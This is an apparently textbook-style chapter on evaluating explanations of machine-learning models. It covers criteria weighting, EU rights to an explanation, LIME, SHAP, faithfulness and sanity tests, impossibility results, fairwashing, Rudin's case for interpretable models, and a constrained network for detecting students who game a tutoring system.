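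### How the weight of the criteria changes

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainability and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria for six uses of an explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, while the workers all considered an investment adviser. The table shows some of the average ratings for four of the uses. Comprehensibility corresponds to intelligibility, and coherence to plausibility.

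| Criterion | Improving the model (experts only) | Assessing what the model can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Communicating uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Coherence | 3.18 | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.27 |

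Faithfulness had the highest average overall, but people assessing a model's capabilities, for instance when starting to use it, would give up some faithfulness for an explanation easier to understand. For an audit, they would give up some ease of understanding for faithfulness. Among the experts, the importance of the criteria varied significantly with the use (p = 0.038), but the type of application made no detectable difference. This suggests that auditors need similar explanations of hiring and medical models, while a doctor needs a different explanation of a medical model than an auditor does.

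Participants put little weight on coherence. This seems to conflict with Pinto and Paquette's claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, although people could value intelligibility without noticing that plausibility contributes to it. The workers cared more than the experts about tailored explanations (3.9 against 3.1 on average), so researchers may misjudge what other readers want. All of these figures come from a small sample's opinions about imagined situations, and most of the differences are smaller than one point. Liao, Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the numbers.

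They nevertheless suggest using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would multiply an explanation's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance rating for the intended use, then add up the results. For example, if the only criteria are faithfulness and comprehensibility, each scored from 0 to 1, explanation A might score 0.9 and 0.5, and explanation B 0.5 and 0.9. A would then have the higher total for an audit (5.99 to 5.57), and B would have the higher total for assessing capabilities (5.87 to 5.81).

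In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a total failure on another. With the weights for assessing capabilities, a perfectly comprehensible explanation with no faithfulness gets 4.24, while one that scores 0.5 on both criteria gets 4.17. Pinto and Paquette's thresholds would exclude the unfaithful explanation before anyone compared totals. Weights are safer for choosing among explanations that have passed such thresholds.

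In spring 2025, twenty researchers returned to the problem at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Their report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), starts from the 2022 list but criticises it for concentrating on technical properties and leaving out considerations such as reliance, mental effort and how well person and model perform together. A longer list would not solve the problem, because one participant, Timo Speith, had already found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

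The participants matched criteria to particular uses. To evaluate explanations for improving a model, they would compare how much people improve it with and without explanations. End users' satisfaction matters less for this use. For an audit, they want explanations that are faithful and stable and that cover as many cases as possible, and they want to test whether the auditor has understood the system. They consider joint performance and reliance irrelevant to auditing.

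Two of their choices are questionable. They treat auditing and assessing capabilities as a single use, although the 2022 participants rated comprehensibility among the most important criteria for one and far lower for the other. They also include the auditor's trust in the system among the measures for an audit. An auditor who correctly discovers discrimination should trust the system less, so a low trust rating could mean the explanation worked.

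The seminar's hiring example matches explanations to individual readers. Stumpf and colleagues expect the model's confidence to be useful to everyone. The hiring manager and watchdogs, such as the company's ethics department or a union, would see how relevant each feature was, which could reveal the use of a protected attribute such as sex. The applicant would be told what would have changed the result. These are designs for experiments, and the report contains no results from them.

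### The person decided about

Unlike the other readers, an applicant has legal rights to an explanation. The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK and Dun & Bradstreet disagreed about what this meant. According to a commentary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, an administrative court in Vienna thought CK should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the values the company had assigned to CK.

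The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it interpreted the phrase as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so, as CDBF reports, a company can't simply hand over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every stage of the process. According to the heading of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

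This standard is close to the criteria in Pinto and Paquette's hierarchy. The explanation has to be faithful to what the company "actually applied", concise and intelligible enough for a lay reader, and useful for challenging the decision. Giving applicants the Zambian ensemble's 300 trees would fail the standard because no applicant could read them. A short account of a simpler substitute model would be easier to read, but it might fail because the company had applied a different model. The Court did not exempt interpretable models. The score M is hardly a complex formula, but a company that used one like it would still be wise to say what each weight multiplies and how it affects the result.

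In the EU, a company also can't refuse a request for an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The kind of secrecy Rudin criticised in COMPAS is therefore not automatically grounds for refusing a request, although the person may not see everything the court sees.

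Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule on automated decisions, the article clearly covers cases in which a person makes the final choice. But its wording refers to the system's role, not its logic, so an organisation might comply while revealing less about the model than the Court required of Dun & Bradstreet. The student in the tutoring case would probably have neither right if the flag led only to a conversation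 with her teacher.

Under the original AI Act, Article 86 would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date covers hiring, education and credit, and the second covers AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not apply to it directly. But the right it grants depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, and people may find that right difficult to enforce until the rules containing the definition apply.

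## Post-hoc explanations: how they are made and whether they are true to the model

The Court of Justice wants people to receive an account of the procedure a company actually applied to their data. A company that uses a black box therefore needs evidence that its post-hoc explanation matches the model. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods for producing such explanations. Both change the input, record the model's output, and produce a feature attribution.

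### LIME

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction of any model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around that case. Suppose a classifier has assigned a message to a discussion group about atheism. LIME then works as follows:

1. It describes the message as a list of words, each present (1) or absent (0).
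2. It makes many altered copies of the message, for example 5,000, by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a few words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

In symbols, f is the black box, x is the case, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. LIME chooses the explanation ξ(x) that minimises the sum of two quantities:

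ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

L measures how badly g imitates f near the case. Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks as the copy gets farther from x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of words.

The classifier in this example correctly classified 94% of the messages held out of training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure is misleading and that the data need cleaning.

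But the explanation also depends on things outside the classifier, including the distance measure, how quickly the weights shrink, and which copies the random deletion produces. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting the linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a list of image patches can't explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't in any particular patch. They also accept that a model may be too irregular near a case for any linear model to fit it. They suggest measuring how closely the linear model matches the black box on the altered copies and showing users the result.

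This suggestion supports a reasonable defence of post-hoc explanations, that an approximation can be good enough for a stated task if its reader knows how large its error is. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that experts who know where an approximation fails can use it to answer "what if" questions, but they wrote in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing approximations and working out where they are reliable. The reader also needs to know the error for the specific question being asked. A student who wants to know whether five more marks would change a prediction needs an explanation that is accurate for that change, and good average accuracy over thousands of altered copies doesn't guarantee this.

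### SHAP

SHAP, the method behind the earlier table of contributions for the failing student, comes from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payment among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payment. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, the contribution of feature i is its *Shapley value*:

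φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output from adding feature i, over all orderings.

For a linear model with independent features, the calculation reduces to multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between its value and the average. For the score M, suppose the class averages are 60, 55 and 50 in the quizzes and 55 in the test. The failing student's test mark of 35 then contributes 0.55 × (35 − 55), or −11 points. His four contributions add up to −17.25, which is his score of 37.25 minus the average score of 54.5.

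Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output in every combination of features, that feature's contribution doesn't fall. The proof doesn't show that these are the properties a reader needs.

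The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The Zambian team's 47 columns have about 141 trillion combinations, so general-purpose software has to estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP does this using LIME, with the weights chosen so that the linear model recovers the Shapley values.

Most models also can't make a prediction when features are missing. The software usually fills the gaps with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. The model may then have to make a prediction for a student unlike any in the records, such as one with a test mark of 35 and quiz marks of 95. Filling the gaps with values that fit the known features avoids such students. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that other researchers have shown this version can give a large contribution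 to a feature that is irrelevant to the model.

### Two models with the same attributions

Suppose the mathematics tutoring program uses only two features: whether a student opened all three hints, and whether she typed the answer within six seconds. A strict model flags her if both are true, and a lenient model flags her if either is true. This student did both, so her input is (1,1) and both models output 1. The explanation compares her with a baseline student who did neither, whose input is (0,0).

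The two features can be added in either order. In the strict model, the first feature added changes nothing, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (0 + 1) / 2, or one half. In the lenient model, the first feature raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature again gets one half.

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
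|---|---|---|
| Output for the student, (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Output after removing both | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | ½ | ½ |
| Weight of each feature in a linear fit to all four inputs | ½ | ½ |
| Constant term of that fit | −¼ | ¼ |
| Weight of each feature if the fit leaves out (0,0) | 1 | 0 |

The student wants to know whether she would have avoided the flag by answering more slowly. She would have under the strict model, but not under the lenient one. The attribution is correct for both models, so she can't use it to work out which one flagged her.

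A linear model of the kind LIME uses does no better if it weights all four inputs equally and she sees only the two feature weights. With one feature removed, the full equation, including the constant term, gives ¼ for the strict model, which is closer to 0, and ¾ for the lenient one, which is closer to 1. The approximation is good enough for her question, but a bar chart of feature weights leaves out the constant term she needs.

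LIME can also concentrate on inputs closer to hers. If it leaves out (0,0), the weights become 1 and 1 for the strict model and 0 and 0 for the lenient one. These weights correctly describe what happens when she changes one feature. But a reader could take the zeros to mean that the lenient model uses neither feature, although changing both would remove the flag. The right neighbourhood depends on the question the reader wants answered, so LIME can't determine it alone.

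One number per feature can't describe how features combine, which is also the problem with the failing student's table of contributions. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a person who will believe that a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It makes little sense to ask how much of this belief depends on the legs. Lundberg and colleagues' table of pairwise effects would show the difference between the two tutoring models, because the interaction is positive in the strict model and negative in the lenient one.

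The small decision tree that predicts failure is also a strict model, since it requires both a test mark below 40 and a third quiz mark below 50. The student can see from his path through the tree that raising either mark above its cut-off would be enough to change the prediction. If the university ran SHAP on the tree and compared him with a student above both cut-offs, each mark would get an attribution of one half, and he could not tell from these values that raising one mark would be enough.

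### Testing faithfulness by comparing outputs

Some post-hoc methods produce a *surrogate*, a simple substitute for the black box. The easiest thing to check about a surrogate is its *fidelity*, which Guidotti and colleagues define as how accurately it imitates the black box. An analyst can measure fidelity as the share of cases in which the two give the same answer.

A surrogate can have high fidelity, meaning that its predictions closely match the black box's, while relying on different features. For example, a surrogate that uses attendance might predict failure for almost the same students as a black box that uses marks, but its explanation would be false. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes experiments by Guidotti that support this concern. Rule-based explanations missed some of the features that mattered, particularly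 when there were many features, and feature attributions left out relevant features or gave them the wrong weight. Stefanowski concludes that a good score on such measures doesn't always mean that an explanation is correct or useful.

### Deleting the important features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. If those features drove the prediction, the output should fall sharply. For an image, the test covers the highest-ranked patches one after another.

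This test is flawed because it creates unnatural inputs. If a classifier was trained only on whole photographs, its output may fall because of the grey squares themselves, not because of what they hide. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replace each patch with a blurred copy of the same region to keep the picture closer to a real one. This reduces the problem, but a photograph with blurred patches is still unusual.

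Interactions between features can also make the test misleading. With the lenient tutoring model, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who removed only the top feature would conclude that the attribution was wrong, even though it was calculated correctly.

Another version of the test, remove-and-retrain, retrains the model without the important features, so that it is fitted to data that lack them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a new model, which may make up for a missing test mark by relying more on the third quiz. Its accuracy then shows how much unique information the test mark contained, which is a fact about the data and only indirectly about the original model.

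### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed changing the model instead of the input to test *saliency maps*, heat maps that mark the pixels supposedly important to an image classifier. First, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. A map that depends on the learned parameters should then change considerably. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that stays the same can't explain how images relate to their correct labels.

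Maps made from plain gradients changed in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values when computing the gradient, hardly changed when the parameters were random. This is why they resemble the output of an edge detector. A developer can't use such a map to find a fault in the model, because it would look much the same if the model had learned nothing.

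Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The method therefore does well if the comparison includes the signs, but badly otherwise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responds to randomisation.

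Binder and colleagues identify two more serious faults. The test favours any map that changes a lot, and random noise changes the most. They prove that a map unrelated to the image or the model can get the best score when the test uses a common measure of image similarity. Noisy gradient maps may therefore do well partly because they are noisy.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, whether trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation, but this similarity would lower its score on the test. When Binder and colleagues used a deletion test on the same methods, guided backpropagation clearly did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation.

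*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. It constructs images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label, so researchers know in advance what a good map should highlight. On these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed the randomisation test. Comparing a map with a known answer gives better evidence than checking whether the map changes, but it shows only that the method works on that kind of task.

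Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier and interprets low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Low similarity rules out a map that merely traces edges, but it can't confirm the regions because noise would produce it too. The test is better suited to rejecting a method than to choosing the best one.

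### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They said two explanations disagreed when they had different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all agreed the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between methods.

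Krishna and colleagues measure the first kind of disagreement by the fraction of their top k features that two explanations share. If one explanation's top three features are the first test, the third quiz and the second quiz, and another's are the first test, the third quiz and gender, their agreement is two thirds. They compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

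Two methods can give bankruptcy opposite signs and both describe the same model correctly, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, while SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far from it. An analyst who knows what each method measures can often choose between them on that basis.

Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence that they are correct. SHAP and the equally weighted linear fit agree completely about the two tutoring models, yet neither shows the student how to avoid the flag. Methods can also share a faulty assumption, such as that features are independent. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations a training goal, so that developers can control how much the explanations agree. This may make the model easier to approximate, but agreement that developers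 have trained for is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

### Measuring stability

Researchers can express stability as a limit on how much an explanation changes for a given change in the input. If E(x) is the explanation of case x, it is stable around x when, for every case x′ within a chosen distance of x,

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The vertical bars stand for the size of a difference, and a smaller L means greater stability. Suppose two students' marks differ only on the test, by 2 marks, and the test contributes 22 points to one student's predicted risk and 28 to the other's. If the other contributions are equal, the explanation has changed by 3 points per mark, so L must be at least 3. Like the weights of the score M, this number depends on the units of the marks, so a threshold for L is meaningless without a common scale.

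The inequality contains the explanation and the input but not the model, so a stable explanation can be false. The program that gives "the first test" as the reason for every prediction has an L of zero, however often that reason is wrong.

Stability can even conflict with accuracy. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Fokkema and colleagues proved that attribution methods with continuous output can give wrong advice near a model's decision boundary, where the right advice switches direction. Any method that satisfies a bound like the one above has continuous output.

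A different conflict arises when a university retrains its model. Suppose the test and the third quiz are strongly correlated, and the old model relies mainly on the test while the new one, which is equally accurate, relies mainly on the quiz. A faithful ranking has to put the test first for the old model and the quiz first for the new one, but a ranking that is stable under retraining has to be the same for both. The analyst could leave the two features unranked, but the ranking would then be incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated like this. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument. The result gives developers a reason to report such features as tied.

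### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a reader can infer from an attribution about a model's behaviour near a case. An analyst might want to know whether raising a feature would raise the output or lower it. She has to decide from the attribution alone. Her *specificity* is the probability that she accepts the first possibility when it is true, and her *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that, for any rule she could use,

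specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. She can't be sure of doing better than a guess.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, so the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline data. It is also *linear*, so when a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
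- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.
- The possible models are varied enough. Whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood, it could continue outside it in straight-line pieces of any slope. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

An invented example with a single feature shows why the result holds. A student with a test mark of 35 has a predicted risk of 70%, and the baseline student, with a mark of 60, has a risk of 40%. Any complete method must attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to the test mark. In one model, the risk falls steadily as the mark rises from 35 to 60. In another, it rises to 80% at a mark of 40 and then falls. Five more marks would therefore lower the student's risk in the first model and raise it in the second,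 but the attribution is the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both.

They think the result matters in practice because people do draw such conclusions. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some rules had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. In general, a value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

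Attributions can also mislead outside the theorem's worst case, including on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a family of curves, too simple for the theorem to apply, in which the sign of the attribution is still wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

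The experiments have two weaknesses. For images, Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a feature, whereas people usually look at regions. And to predict the effect of raising a feature, they assumed that a larger positive attribution meant a larger output. This rule can fail even for the score M, where the failing student's test mark contributes −11 points because it is below average, although every extra mark raises his score. Anyone who knows the average can correct for this in a linear model, so some of the failure may come from the rule and not from SHAP. They chose the rule because others had used attributions in this way, so the experiment is a fair test of that practice.

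*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for extremely simple functions as soon as one group of features is correlated. It proposes assigning contributions to groups of features instead of single ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In the tutoring example, one query with a slower answer would show the student whether it removes the flag. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that an analyst testing whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark would need about 20,000 queries to detect the sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, assuming a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

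### Making an unfair model look fair

So far the errors have been accidental. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show that a company could choose a misleading explanation on purpose. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a black box but are less unfair. It minimises

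(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The error here is the share of cases where the rules and the black box disagree. A dishonest company would set β high, look through the resulting rule lists and present the most convenient one as the explanation of its model.

The researchers tried this on two black boxes, each an ensemble of decision trees. One used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend.

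| | Income model | Reoffending model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the black box | 0.13 (by sex) | 0.17 (by race) |
| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement between the two | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature of the income model but the least important feature of the rule list. An auditor who saw only the rules would have little reason to suspect discrimination. For the reoffending model, the rules' predictions differed from the model's in a quarter of the cases, and an auditor who required high fidelity would have rejected them.

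High fidelity isn't a sufficient defence, however. Suppose a black box approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women. A surrogate that approved the same people and another 130 women would appear fair, with equal approval rates for men and women, and would still agree with the black box in 93.5% of cases. All the disagreements concern women, but the overall figure doesn't show this.

Explanations of single decisions are even easier to manipulate, because the rules have to match the black box only for the person who complained. In the income data, LaundryML with β at 0.9 found a rule list with no measured unfairness among similar people for every rejected woman whose case the researchers examined. Each woman could have received an explanation that gave the correct outcome but hid the model's bias.

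The person who receives such a set of rules can't tell that the company never used it. An auditor who can submit cases to the black box can detect this kind of unfairness without the surrogate, by counting how many men and how many women the model itself approves.

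## Models built to be interpretable: how they explain themselves and where that fails

LaundryML can hide an unfair model because the rules it produces are separate from the model that makes the decisions. Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read directly. This works only if readable models predict well enough and their readers draw the right conclusions, and researchers dispute both points.

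### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, it could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

Rudin also describes practical problems with COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know they need to. The large number of inputs also makes mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three inputs, the figure would be about 3%.

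Courts might accept these problems if black boxes predicted much better. Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get interpretability, and she gives three main examples:

- A list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.
- In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature. It won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on these data.
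- In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

All three examples come from projects in which Rudin took part. COMPAS, a score designed by hand, is also easy to match. The examples are enough to refute the idea that a model must give up accuracy to be readable, but they don't show how often an equally accurate readable model exists.

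### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin's more general argument uses the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often predict about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. If the best model for predicting student failure correctly predicts the outcome for 75% of students and the tolerance is 1% of that figure, the set contains every model that is right for at least 74.25%.

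Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why such a set might include a simple model:

1. Many outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Two students with identical marks may get different results in the final examination, so the data are *noisy*.
2. Complex models fit some of this noise and then do worse on new cases, so analysts switch to a simpler family of models.
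3. Within the simpler family, a larger share of the models perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones closely. If the set of good models is large, some of them are therefore likely to be simple.

The fourth step is only probable, and an analyst still has to find the simple model. Rudin's programs search for the model with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times its size. With λ at 0.01, five rules with 24% error score 0.29 and fifteen rules with 20% error score 0.35, so the program selects the five. Finding the best list is computationally hard, although Rudin reports that her group's software did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

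She limits the argument to noisy problems. Labelling a photograph involves little chance, since it either contains a chair or doesn't, and she grants that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing. For most noisy tabular datasets, she expects small decision trees or additive models to do about as well as black boxes.

Rudin's claim also depends on what counts as simple. The tree ensembles of Lundberg and colleagues were more accurate than linear models on three medical datasets, but Rudin considers linear models too simple for such data. The risk that a person will be arrested again, for example, falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can represent this with a curve, but a linear model has only one weight for age. This answers the objection from the medical datasets, but additive models are harder to read, because a person has to read a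 whole curve for each feature instead of one number. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the easiest models to read are accurate enough.

Some recent work supports the claim that good models are plentiful. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) studies hybrid models, in which readable rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. On certain datasets, it finds many near-optimal models even at very small tolerances. This is weak evidence for Rudin's fourth step, because there are more of these models when the rules decide fewer of the cases.

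The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for readers of interpretable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have substantially different structures, and that researchers have hardly studied which one to show users. A developer could choose the model that looks most reasonable, or the one least embarrassing to the company. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many with similar accuracy. It cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with almost the same accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs. It addresses this by restricting the set of possible models during training.

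How much the existence of other good models matters depends on the reader's purpose. A refused applicant wants to know about the model used to refuse her, and its rules are no less true because others exist. The other models matter more to a scientist who wants to learn what causes reoffending, or to a student who plans next term's work around the rules of a model that the university may replace.

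Rudin proposes two policies. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, weaker policy would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It would also produce the evidence that the dispute lacks, because it would require a comparison for each application.

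### A neural network made of readable patterns

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes a real counterpart to the hypothetical tutoring program. Pinto and Paquette trained a neural network to detect students who "game the system", for example by guessing or by extracting answers from the hints. They wanted to see whether the network could learn patterns that people can read.

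Their data come from 59 students who used an algebra program, Cognitive Tutor, for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 short sequences of actions and found gaming in 6.8% of them. Pinto and Paquette used only the sequences with five actions. They represented each sequence as a grid with a column for each action and a row for each feature. A cell is 1 if the feature is present, for instance if the student asked for help or entered an answer similar to the previous one, and 0 otherwise.

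The network contains *filters*, which are smaller grids of weights covering three consecutive actions. The software slides each filter along the sequence and looks for the position where it fits best. In an ordinary network of this type, the weights can be any numbers, and a further layer of learned weights combines the results. A weight of −0.37 in such a filter would mean little to a teacher. Pinto and Paquette therefore added four penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

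L = L_BCE + γ₁L_bin + γ₂L_min + γ₃L_sub + γ₄L_poss

L_BCE measures how far the predictions are from the expert's labels, and each γ determines the strength of a penalty. The penalties work as follows:

- L_bin pushes every weight W towards 0 or 1 by adding |W² − W|. A weight of 0.5 costs 0.25, while weights of 0 and 1 cost nothing.
- L_min discourages filters that require many features in one action. If w is the number of positive weights for that action, the cost is r^(a − w) − b, or zero if that is negative. With r = 0.5, a = 3 and b = 1 (invented settings), three features cost nothing and five cost 3.
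- L_sub allows at most one type of submission per action, because a student can't ask for help and submit an answer in the same action. Two types cost 1.
- L_poss prevents other impossible combinations. Some features occur only with help requests and others only with attempted answers. The penalty squares the share of each group that the filter uses and adds the smaller result. A filter that uses half the help features and a fifth of the attempt features pays 0.04, the smaller of 0.25 and 0.04. One that uses only a single group pays nothing.

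The penalties make each filter readable, but the network could still combine the filters in an obscure way. Pinto and Paquette therefore replaced the usual final layer with one that has no learned weights of its own. For each filter, it calculates the fraction of positive weights that coincide with a 1 in the student's data.

One of the patterns that an expert had written down in earlier research shows how this works. It has five positive weights when written as a filter:

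| Action | What the pattern requires | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Help request | Yes | Yes |
| First | Searching for the last hint, which gives the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Incorrect answer | Yes | Yes |
| Third | Incorrect answer | Yes | Yes |
| Third | Answer similar to an earlier one | Yes | No |
| Score | | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

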